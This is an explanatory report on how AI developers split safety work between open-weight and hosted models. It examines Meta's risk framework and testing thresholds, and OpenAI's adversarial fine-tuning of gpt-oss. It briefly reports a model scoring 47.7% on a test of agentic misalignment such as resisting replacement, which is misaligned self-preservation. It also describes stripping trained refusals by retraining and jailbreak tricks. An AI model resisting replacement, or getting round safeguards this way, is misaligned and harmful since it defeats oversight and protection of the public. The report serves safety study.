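# Safety Investment by AI Developers That Release Some Models Openly and Keep Others Closed

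## Open and closed models from the same company, and what counts as safety investment

A language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly all of its ability comes from a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Some AI companies publish the weights of certain models, known as open-weight models, for anyone to download. They keep their strongest models on their own servers, where customers pay for access, and these are known as closed or hosted models. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all offer both kinds. A company's flagship is its strongest publicly available model.

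Companies that release some models openly and keep others closed have to divide their safety work between the two. They have reason to take extra care before releasing a model's weights, because nobody can undo the release. But hosted models bring in the fees, so companies may prefer to put the effort there. Finding out which consideration affects their decisions more requires knowing what a release gives away, which models to compare, and what counts as safety effort.

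### What a download contains and what the developer gives up

Weights begin as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a computer measures the error and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else. The finished file and a modest amount of code to do the arithmetic are enough to run the model. Developers generally don't release the training text with the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for a data recipe, but none of the sixteen notable open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes one. "Open-weight" therefore describes a more limited release than "open source".

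Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at each step. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. In the common two-byte format, the weights would take up about 1,630 gigabytes, more than the computers' combined maximum of 1,024, so the owner has to store them at reduced precision. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes and fit. The owner can then run the model without a connection to Meta.

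The owner of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means changing its weights by continuing the training on examples the owner chooses. Meta points users to a software tool for this. The examples might be a hospital's discharge letters or answers to requests that Meta trained the model to refuse. An owner can also rent the model out, and Meta names several hosting firms that do so, including Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten. When someone uses Muse Spark Open through one of these firms, the firm hosts the model, not Meta.

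A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, patch it or monitor how people use it. A company can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off or sending requests to a different one. If the company deletes an open-weight model from its page on Hugging Face, the site where developers commonly share models, the copies people have already made still work.

Patching fails for a similar reason. In November 2026, Microsoft replaced Phi-4-mini with a newer model, Aion Instruct, as the built-in model of its Edge browser (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Microsoft could do this because it controls which model Edge downloads, but it can't replace the copies of Phi-4-mini that people downloaded themselves. This hardly matters for an ordinary bug, because most users want the fix. It matters more for a safety flaw, because the people who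 want to exploit the flaw have the least reason to update.

A developer can monitor use of a hosted model because requests pass through its machines, where staff and software can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. When the model runs on a user's own computer, the developer doesn't see the requests. Microsoft rightly advertises this as a privacy benefit of Aion Instruct, but it also means Microsoft will not learn what people do with the downloaded weights unless somebody tells it.

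Some control over an open model remains after its release. A firm that hosts the model can add its own filters, and a licence may give the developer grounds to object to a particular use. Neither constrains a person who runs the model at home and ignores the licence.

### The four companies' models in December 2026

| Company | Open-weight models | Closed models | Main obstacle to a fair comparison |
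|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4, in five sizes up to 31 billion parameters | Gemini, now at Gemini 4 | Google designs Gemma to be small |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Fifteen months separate the two releases |
| Microsoft | Phi; Aion Instruct, 2.3 billion parameters (November 2026) | MAI models, such as MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI Code 2 | Microsoft's main products run mostly on other companies' models |
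| Meta | Muse Glimmer; Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters (October 2026) | Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Muse Wonder is a newer and stronger model than Muse Spark |

Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, describes the open Gemma 4 models as built from the research behind the closed Gemini 3. The smallest run on phones and hobbyist computers, and the largest on a good consumer graphics card. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced an additional size in June, after the initial launch. In late November, Google DeepMind's official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still led with Gemma 4.

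OpenAI has gone longer without releasing a new open-weight model. It released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Between July and early November 2026, OpenAI's listed releases included GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but no open-weight model. On 17 November, Microsoft began selling GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol through its cloud platform (Microsoft, 2026).

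Meta regrouped its AI staff into Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (The Next Web, 2026) described the release as a break with the company's downloadable Llama series. Meta resumed open releases that August.

Microsoft's open and closed models are the hardest of the four pairs to compare. Its best-known AI product, the Copilot assistant, has depended largely on other companies' models. In July 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models still handled most of Copilot's traffic, with Microsoft's MAI models taking over selected features where cost or data-location rules favoured them. Comparing Phi with Copilot therefore mostly means comparing Microsoft's safety work with OpenAI's. Comparing Phi with MAI covers only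 Microsoft's own models, but MAI is a poor stand-in for the product that earns the money because most Copilot requests go to other models.

It is also hard to say how much credit Microsoft should get for the behaviour of its Phi models. *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the Phi family as distilled from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so Phi may have picked up some of the caution OpenAI trained into its models.

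At its 2026 developer conference, Microsoft promised that outside developers would be able to tune the weights of its MAI models directly through Fireworks and Baseten (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). If the weights stay on those firms' machines, customers can change a model's behaviour but the host can still cut off their access, which puts this arrangement somewhere between open and closed. Most MAI models are not available for download, according to *MAI (Microsoft)*, a reference page of modest authority on systems-analysis.ru. The main exception it lists is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that Microsoft retrained.

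Microsoft is changing both its large and its small models. In October, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), relaying Business Insider in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*, reported that Microsoft had finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A month later, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced MAI Code 2 and a cybersecurity model, among others. On the small side, Aion Instruct is replacing Phi Silica, the Phi model inside Windows, under a plan described in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026). Aion Instruct's weights are on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. If MAI models come to run most of Copilot, Microsoft will become a much better test case.

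### Safety investment and the traces it leaves

Safety investment is the staff time, computing power, money and forgone or delayed releases that a developer devotes to reducing harm from a model. This definition is hard to apply because companies use "safety" for several kinds of work. In the safety section of its Gemma 4 page, for example, Google DeepMind promises "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols as our proprietary models". This security can stop an intruder from corrupting a model during training, which matters for any model. It can also prevent theft of the weights, but that protection is no longer useful once Google publishes them. Readers cannot tell from this promise how hard anyone looked for ways to misuse Gemma.

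What counts as safety work is similarly unclear in Microsoft AI's announcement at Build. The announcement's passage on safety and security mentions protection against voice cloning, which plainly reduces harm, and a reduction in "over-refusals", cases where a model turns down a harmless request. Reducing over-refusals is worthwhile and takes staff time. It is closer to product quality than to harm reduction, though a generous count could put it in either category.

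Safety work that serves both open and closed models is harder to account for. Suppose a company spends S on shared work, such as a filter that strips dangerous material from training data, O on work for the open model alone, and C on work for the closed model alone. The open model benefits from S + O and the closed model from S + C, so which one gets more depends only on O and C. But S still counts towards whether the open model is safe enough, and a company can truthfully describe an open model as the product of extensive safety work even when O is close to zero. A claim that an open model went through "the same" process as the flagship may therefore refer only to the shared work.

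In 2026, Microsoft openly released HARC, a family of models it described as "safety-aligned", which is hosted on Hugging Face. Two of the models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that Microsoft's researchers retrained. It would be a stretch to count this work as investment in the safety of Phi, and more of a stretch to count it as investment in the safety of MAI.

None of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta is known to have disclosed its safety spending by model line. Outsiders have to infer it from the tests a company ran, the computing power it used, the outside reviewers it brought in, the authors it named, the releases it delayed and the models it withheld.

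Test results are the evidence of safety investment that companies publish most readily. Meta reported that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under its safety framework, the written policy that sets danger thresholds for its models, and that the model met the requirements for release. It put detailed results in the model card, a short document published with the weights, and promised a full report later. Outsiders can learn from this that staff tested the open model itself rather than assuming it would behave like its closed counterpart. They can't learn how much work the tests took. An automated set of multiple-choice questions might take an afternoon and a study with working biologists several months, yet each can appear as one row in a table of results. A company may also have run tests that it left out, so a missing result doesn't show that no test was done.

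Computing power would be the closest measure of safety investment if companies broke it down by purpose. The figures that become public can be about something other than safety. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told staff that MAI-Base-2 took a quarter of the computing power OpenAI had used for a comparable model, but that number covers only pretraining, the first long pass over text. Even a figure for later training would be hard to interpret, because one run can teach a model both to write better code and to refuse dangerous requests.

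A company's use of outside reviewers is better evidence that it takes safety seriously than of how much it spends. Bringing them in before release means giving them access and time, and risking an embarrassing finding. But their involvement alone does not show how long they had or whether the company changed anything as a result. Once a model's weights are public, any researcher can examine them without asking, so a developer might reasonably commission fewer reviews of its open models. However, if a flaw is found after release, the developer cannot fix it in copies people have already downloaded.

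The number of named authors on a safety paper roughly indicates how many people worked on it, but it is a poor measure of their hours. One person may have worked on it for a year and another for a week. Companies also differ in how they assign credit, and a specialist named on the open model's paper may spend most of the year on the flagship model.

A delayed release is good evidence of safety investment only where the company gives safety as the reason and describes what it did with the time. Holding back a finished model means giving up revenue or attention, which seems a bigger sacrifice than other signals of safety investment require, but companies often delay for commercial or technical reasons. Muse Spark came out late, for example, and an outsider who saw only the missed date could have mistaken the delay for caution, but The Next Web attributed it to the model falling short of rivals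 in reasoning, coding and writing.

The same doubt applies more strongly to withheld weights. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, The Next Web interpreted the decision as protecting a competitive advantage. Keeping a model closed may well reduce risk, but it counts as a sacrifice for safety only if the company would otherwise have released the weights, which outsiders can rarely establish.

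None of these traces supports a confident dollar estimate, but several that point to the same conclusion about the same model are much stronger evidence than one.

### Comparing models of equal capability

Even if the traces showed that closed models get more safety work, the difference could have an innocent explanation. Open models are usually smaller and weaker than the same company's closed models, and a weaker model may need less testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* calls the Gemma models "lightweight", and nobody would expect a model built for a phone to be tested as thoroughly as a flagship.

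OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safety effort to capability. In September 2026 the company judged that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This policy would lead to a large gap in safety work between Astra and gpt-oss even if OpenAI gave no thought to which of them was open.

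Test scores from spring 2026 show how far a company's open models can trail its closed ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Google DeepMind reported 84.3% for the largest Gemma 4 model, which is open, and 43.4% for the smallest. The closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% in a comparison that Meta published alongside Muse Spark, according to The Next Web. The two companies may have run the test differently, but taken at face value, the scores mean that the largest Gemma made nearly three times as many errors as Gemini, and the smallest about ten times as many.

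Size alone is a poor guide to capability. Google DeepMind's chart of scores from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, puts the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 1451 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, roughly four times as large, at 1354. Under the usual rating formula, a model with a 97-point lead wins about 64% of head-to-head votes. Closed models are also not always larger than open ones. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1* gives 35 billion active parameters for that model, fewer than the 42 billion in Meta's downloadable Muse Spark Open. Open and closed models should be matched on their ability to do harm, for instance in biology or hacking, which neither parameter counts nor popular votes measure directly.

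Comparing models without accounting for capability can hide the effect of openness on safety work. Suppose a company spends 100 staff-weeks on safety work for its closed flagship, 30 on a weaker open model, and 20 on a closed model exactly as capable as the open one. The open model seems neglected next to the flagship, but it got 10 weeks more than the equally capable closed model. Its 70-week shortfall against the flagship combines 80 fewer weeks because it is weaker and 10 more because it is open. Only the 10-week difference is relevant to whether openness attracts safety work.

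Companies seldom have open and closed models that match this closely, but some pairs come closer than others. Gemma 4 is best compared with one of the smaller hosted Gemini models, and gpt-oss with the models OpenAI was selling in the summer of 2025. Industry-wide figures can't replace these comparisons. Mozilla, citing the research group Epoch AI, says open models lag closed ones by about four months on average, but that figure compares the best open model from any company with the best closed model from any company. Within OpenAI, the gap between gpt-oss and the current flagship is fifteen months.

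Meta offers the best natural comparison. It describes Muse Spark Open as the open-weight version of Muse Spark, so the two should be fairly close in ability, and it says the open version had additional safety post-training because its weights are open. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. If Meta's description is accurate, openness itself led to extra safety work on a model of roughly the same capability. Meta did not say how much extra work it did, and the hosted Muse Spark has protections around it that a downloaded model lacks, so the comparison doesn't show which version received more safety investment overall.

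A company that spends the same amount on safety for its open and closed models could still be spending too little on the open ones. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can quickly restrict it. The developer can't do that with an open-weight model after release, and people may later build tools that get more out of the same weights. This is a reason to test an open model more than an equally capable closed one. The argument is weaker when equally capable weights from other developers are already online, because the marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more release adds, may then be small.

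## How companies decide which models to release openly

Before a company publishes a model's weights, it has to judge what people could do with them. Meta's decisions in 2026 are the easiest to follow because the company has published its rules and many of its test results. It kept Muse Spark closed in April, released a small open model called Muse Glimmer in August, and published the weights of a later version of Muse Spark in October.

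The 7 April 2026 version of Meta's safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers three kinds of catastrophe: chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the same standards apply to open models, models behind a controlled interface, and closed models. The permitted level of risk is the same for all three, but an open model has to stay within it even when an attacker can change the weights.

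### From test results to a decision

Meta starts with how it plans to release a model. It can limit the model to staff, a few vetted outsiders, or a small share of product users, or offer it to everyone who uses Meta's products or anyone who wants to download it. The plan affects which tests the model needs, so Meta has to consider openness well before the final release decision.

Staff then typically test how dangerous the model is without safeguards. The rules are most specific for cybersecurity. Staff give the model simple hacking exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allow ten tries at each. If it succeeds on fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not deploy it until staff have tried it on harder tasks. These include breaking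 into a company-sized network without setting off standard alarms, and exploiting a critical flaw in popular software. In Meta's examples, one such success confirms the "high" rating.

A model can reach the 75% bar, and so trigger the harder tests, even if it fails nearly nine tries in ten. If a model has a chance p of solving an exercise on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when p is about 13%. A bar this low is sensible for a screening test meant to rule danger out.

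A "high" rating means deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to an attack that might end in catastrophe. The top rating, "critical", applies if even continued development could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned form of release. At either level, Meta may still deploy the model if it adds safeguards and shows that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

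Meta's release decisions therefore depend heavily on how much it judges a safeguard to reduce risk. For biology, it gives an illustrative minimum standard based on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the requests use known tricks for getting around refusals. A model could therefore pass even if a trick led it to give dangerous answers to 60% of the requests. Meta says it may raise these figures for more capable models.

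Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the model, asks for more tests or orders more safeguards. The Chief AI Officer also oversees the testing, so one executive can be responsible for both the tests and the decision. The rules limit what these executives may release but don't require Meta to release anything, and Meta says it may consider factors other than catastrophic risk in its final decisions. Meta can therefore keep a model closed even if it passes every test, so keeping it closed doesn't show that the model failed one.

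### Why safeguards on the company's servers don't count for an open release

Model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals, are part of a model's weights. System-level safeguards are added around a hosted model and include filters on questions and answers, usage limits, account monitoring and bans, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them.

Suppose a model's trained refusals stop 80% of dangerous requests, and a filter on the company's servers catches 90% of the rest, so that 2% succeed. A downloaded copy runs without that filter, so 20% succeed. If the downloader then fine-tunes the refusals away, nearly all dangerous requests succeed. A company that approved an open release because of the 2% figure would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of almost fifty. For open models, the most important property of a safeguard is its tamper resistance, the degree to which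 it survives attempts to remove it by further training or editing.

Meta's rules follow the same logic. When staff test a closed model's safeguards, they assume attackers can only send it requests, but for an open model they must also consider "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". If Meta is considering releasing the weights, it also commits to training the model further in the dangerous subject, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. The same model could therefore be rated "moderate" as a hosted service and "high" as a download. But Meta gives no figure for how much money or computing power it assumes the attacker has, and a test against a poorly equipped attacker would be much easier to pass.

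Meta's rules also apply the stronger tests to hosted models that customers can fine-tune. If Microsoft followed those rules, it would run the tests on the MAI models it plans to let customers tune through Fireworks and Baseten. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI took a similar approach and fine-tuned the model as an attacker might.

### Muse Spark: "high risk" without safeguards, and closed

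Muse Spark's risk rating depended on its safeguards. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta assessed the model without safeguards as likely "high risk" in chemistry and biology, because staff could not rule out that it would materially help an attacker. Meta then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by adding refusals and two safeguards that would not protect a downloaded copy: mechanisms to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring for people who might be planning an attack.

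Muse Spark had a high refusal score on BioTIER, 98.0%, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Meta ran its refusal tests on the deployed system, so the score includes the effect of any protections around the model. It doesn't measure how often the bare weights would refuse, before or after fine-tuning.

Elsewhere in the report, Meta says that attackers seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark itself and 8.2% of the time against the Meta AI assistant built on it. Most of the resistance in that test apparently came from the model rather than the system around it. That is encouraging for an open release only if the resistance survives further training.

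Meta found the remaining risk acceptable for Muse Spark inside Meta AI. That is not a finding that the weights were too dangerous to publish. To publish them, however, Meta would have needed evidence under its own rules that they were safe enough without monitoring and in the hands of someone able to retrain them.

Meta adopted these rules on 7 April, the day before it published its account of Muse Spark's safety work. The previous version, from February 2025, listed "Do not release" as the measure for a high-risk model, while the new one lists "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main test for a high or critical rating, so a model can now count as high risk even if an attacker has other ways to achieve the same result. More models are therefore likely to be rated high risk, but the rating now has milder consequences.

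That change favours closed releases. A high-risk model can now be released if its safeguards are good enough, and a hosted model can have every kind of safeguard an open one can, plus those that run on the server.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, later said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons related to security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had already promised in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Neither statement describes a test that Muse Spark would have failed as an open model.

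### Muse Glimmer: outside the definition of frontier AI

Muse Glimmer, which followed in August, has 30 billion parameters and runs on consumer hardware. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. Meta had to decide whether the framework applied to Glimmer before asking whether the model was safe enough under it.

The framework covers "Frontier AI", and a new model can qualify in several ways. It qualifies if its training uses at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or if it is very likely to be more capable in one of the danger areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere. It also qualifies if it is probably at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. Muse Spark has been such a model since April.

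Meta judged that Glimmer did not qualify because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta explains this in Glimmer's model card, which Unsloth, a company that adapts open models for local use, reproduces on its *Muse-Glimmer-30B* page. Meta still assessed the model "as a matter of prudence", testing its knowledge of chemistry and biology and its ability to solve laboratory problems. The table compares these results with those for three other open-weight models and for Muse Spark in April. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much larger than the others in Glimmer's comparison.

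| Test (% score) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| VCT (virology) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
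| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Glimmer scored below both Kimi K3 and Muse Spark on all six tests. Meta argued on grounds of marginal risk that Glimmer was unlikely to make new attacks possible, since larger open models could already do more. Meta also separately tested the practical obstacles that usually stop attackers, and again reached a rating of "moderate or lower". The results make a reasonable case for the release, although the card doesn't mention testing a copy that staff had deliberately made more dangerous.

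Meta tested Glimmer less for cybersecurity and loss of control. It inferred "moderate or lower" ratings because Glimmer was broadly weaker than the original Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings.

The cyber inference is plausible. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the exercises in Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, on the first try. But it scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten attack scenarios, and Meta based its rating mainly on the gap between the model's skills and those a serious attack would need. A weaker model should fall further short. However, Meta also listed monitoring for cyber misuse as an additional control on Muse Spark, and Glimmer's users can run it where Meta can't monitor them. If Glimmer had counted as frontier AI, the open-weight rules would also have required Meta to measure its hacking ability after fine-tuning.

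The inference about loss of control is weaker, because that risk depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on the "agentic misalignment" test, which measures harmful behaviour, such as resisting replacement, when a model acts on its own. Lower is better, and Meta's example of an acceptable score is at most 50%. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. A smaller model distilled from Muse Spark might behave better or worse, and we can't tell which from its lower ability. Meta can reply that bad tendencies matter less in a model too weak to act on them, and it applies the 50% limit only to models above a certain skill level. That reply would be more convincing with a direct measurement of Glimmer's skill.

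Google DeepMind and Microsoft also wrote their safety frameworks with frontier models in mind, so the frameworks may not cover Gemma and Phi, which are small by design. If a framework doesn't cover a model, the developer may still test the model but hasn't publicly committed to testing it or acting on the results.

Meta's comparison table gives a competitor's measurements of Gemma, though not of Phi. The largest Gemma 4 model beat Glimmer on four of the six tests and came within four points of Muse Spark on MBCT and HPCT. It also came fairly close to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's closed flagship of the spring, whose scores in Meta's April report were 3 to 14 points higher on five of the tests. Gemma was ahead on MBCT, 50.6% to 48.0%. The tests cover knowledge and problem-solving, and they don't show that Gemma could guide someone through a real attack. But the results show that a model small enough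 for a consumer graphics card can have nearly as much knowledge of dangerous biology as a flagship, so being "lightweight" is a poor reason to skip the testing.

### Muse Spark Open: what changed between April and October

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it already had two newer closed releases. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the open model as version 1.2, which is not the version whose weights Meta withheld in April. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reported the release of version 1.3 on 2 September and noted that Meta would not say whether it would open the weights. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a more capable series, available through the company's paid interface.

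The difference between versions doesn't explain why Meta was willing to publish. Updates usually make a model more capable, and Meta has not said that 1.2 contains less knowledge of chemistry or biology than its predecessor. If 1.2 was at least as advanced as the April model, it counted as frontier AI under the April rules, and the tests for open weights applied to it in full.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety post-training, but the open version lost the detection and monitoring that had helped bring the April model's rating down. To pass under the April rules, either the new model's unprotected, fine-tuned form had to no longer be "high risk", or its trained refusals had to hold up well enough against people who could retrain it. The second would be an impressive technical result, especially as the release included software support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement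 learning. Meta reported in its announcement that the model met the thresholds, but did not report which condition it satisfied.

Meta may also have changed its rules again. It evaluated the model under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a new name, and the announcement doesn't describe any differences from the April version. The name alone isn't evidence that Meta relaxed its standards, because a company can rename a policy without changing its thresholds.

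The April rules list a move "from a closed deployment to an open release" as an example of a change that calls for a prompt update to the safety report. Meta published the weights before the full report, so outside experts can't check the company's reasoning until it is too late to stop the release. Copies have also spread beyond Meta's own page, including Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which is converted for local use.

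Rival open models had also improved. By August, Kimi K3 was roughly level with the April Muse Spark in chemistry and biology, ahead on three of the six tests in the table and behind on the other three. Anyone who wanted help in those fields from a downloadable model could probably get it without Meta.

But if competition from open models was enough to justify publishing in October, much of the same argument already applied in April. When Meta tested Muse Spark on the practical obstacles to an attack, it also tested three unnamed open models. The strongest scored 56.3 on biological threats, compared with 50.0 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* likewise found that the closed Muse Spark lagged behind the open DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most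 benchmarks.

It is also unclear whether Meta's rules allow that argument. The framework covers only catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". Read literally, this means comparing a model with a world that has no such AI, so Kimi K3's release shouldn't lower another model's rating. Yet Meta compared Glimmer with larger open models when it explained why Glimmer was unlikely to enable new attacks. If Meta reasoned the same way about Muse Spark Open, other companies' releases in effect loosened its standard.

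Comparing models in this way makes sense for judging marginal risk, but every company can make the same argument. Muse Spark Open looks harmless next to Kimi K3, the next model looks harmless next to Muse Spark Open, and the total risk from open models keeps growing even though no single release seems to add much.

The known changes do not fully explain the reversal on safety grounds. Meta did additional safety work but has not shown that this work replaced the protections that an open model loses. The arrival of Muse Wonder explains the timing at least as well.

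### Whether withholding a model is a safety cost

When a company keeps a model closed for safety, outside developers don't build on it or improve it, and they may adopt a rival's instead. This should matter to Meta because, as Kitson reported, Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the sector and wants its centre of gravity to stay in the United States. On that view, every strong model Meta withholds gives Chinese developers a better chance to set the standard.

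Keeping a model closed for safety reasons also protects the company's revenue. If Meta opened a model, it would gain some amount A from wider adoption and lose revenue R because customers could run the model themselves or rent it from another firm. If R is larger than A, Meta would keep the model closed even if it were perfectly safe, so withholding it for safety costs nothing. If A is larger and Meta still keeps the model closed for safety reasons, it gives up A − R.

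R is probably low for a small model like Glimmer, because few people would pay much for a hosted model that a good home computer can run, but it is probably high for Muse Wonder. The models that are most dangerous to publish therefore tend to be the ones a company would want to sell anyway. This makes it hard to show either that Meta made a sacrifice for safety by keeping Muse Wonder closed or that safety played no part in the decision.

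The commercial explanation fits the October releases well. Meta sold access to its best model and published an older one, which it could still advertise as the most capable open-weight model from the United States. The open model's licence has limited commercial terms, so Meta might still earn revenue from it. The explanation fits April less well because Muse Spark trailed the best open models, which left Meta little technical lead to protect. For the same reason, though, an open release might have attracted few users.

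European law offers a further, probably small, incentive. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, and Kitson presented the release of Muse Spark Open as consistent with that exemption. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and Constantin observed that it doesn't extend to frontier models. The exemption is a more plausible incentive for Glimmer, which Meta released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

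Meta's public arguments for openness don't establish its motives. In August, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that "rather than centralizing superintelligence, we should distribute it widely". Kitson also noted that Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Two months after the essay, Meta withheld Muse Wonder's weights. A company can give everyone access to a hosted assistant without publishing the model behind it, so this doesn't strictly contradict the essay. But Meta still controls the model, and the essay's argument against centralised power applies to that arrangement too.

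Evidence also supports the safety explanation. Meta documented a likely "high risk" rating in April and did extra work before releasing version 1.2's weights. It published those weights at least six weeks after version 1.3 arrived. The delay was a sacrifice for safety if Meta spent it making the weights safer, but it was product planning if the weights were ready and Meta was waiting for Muse Wonder.

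Muse Spark 1.3 could help show whether Meta keeps models closed for commercial or safety reasons, because Muse Wonder has already replaced it as Meta's strongest model. If 1.3 is no more dangerous than 1.2 after fine-tuning and Meta still keeps it closed, a commercial motive would be more likely. If 1.3 proves clearly more dangerous and Meta withholds it until it has safeguards that survive retraining, Meta would have a much stronger claim to be acting for safety.

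## Testing what an attacker could make of the weights before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers gave the model a set of long questions about creating biological threats. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing, and the copy scored 62.5%. The information was already in the original weights, so the first score didn't measure what the model knew.

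Companies often judge a model's safety by sending it dangerous requests and counting the refusals. For an open model, this gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. Its safeguards are much easier to remove than a closed model's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Adversarial fine-tuning gives a developer a closer estimate of what an attacker could make of the weights. The developer trains its own model as an attacker might and tests the result before deciding whether to publish the original. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this as a necessary step before any open-weight release. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the clearest public example. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes that study's method, which it calls "malicious fine-tuning", and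 most of the results.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The researchers wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, and whether the result would be more dangerous than models people could already download. They studied biology and cybersecurity but left out the third danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI that speeds up AI research, because the model was far from the "High" threshold in that area and they doubted a little extra training would change that.

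The imagined attacker knows machine learning well, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on a finished one.

Most of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left general ability largely intact.

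For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web while answering public and in-house questions. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert mistakes into published laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They chose this exercise because, in early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding such mistakes.

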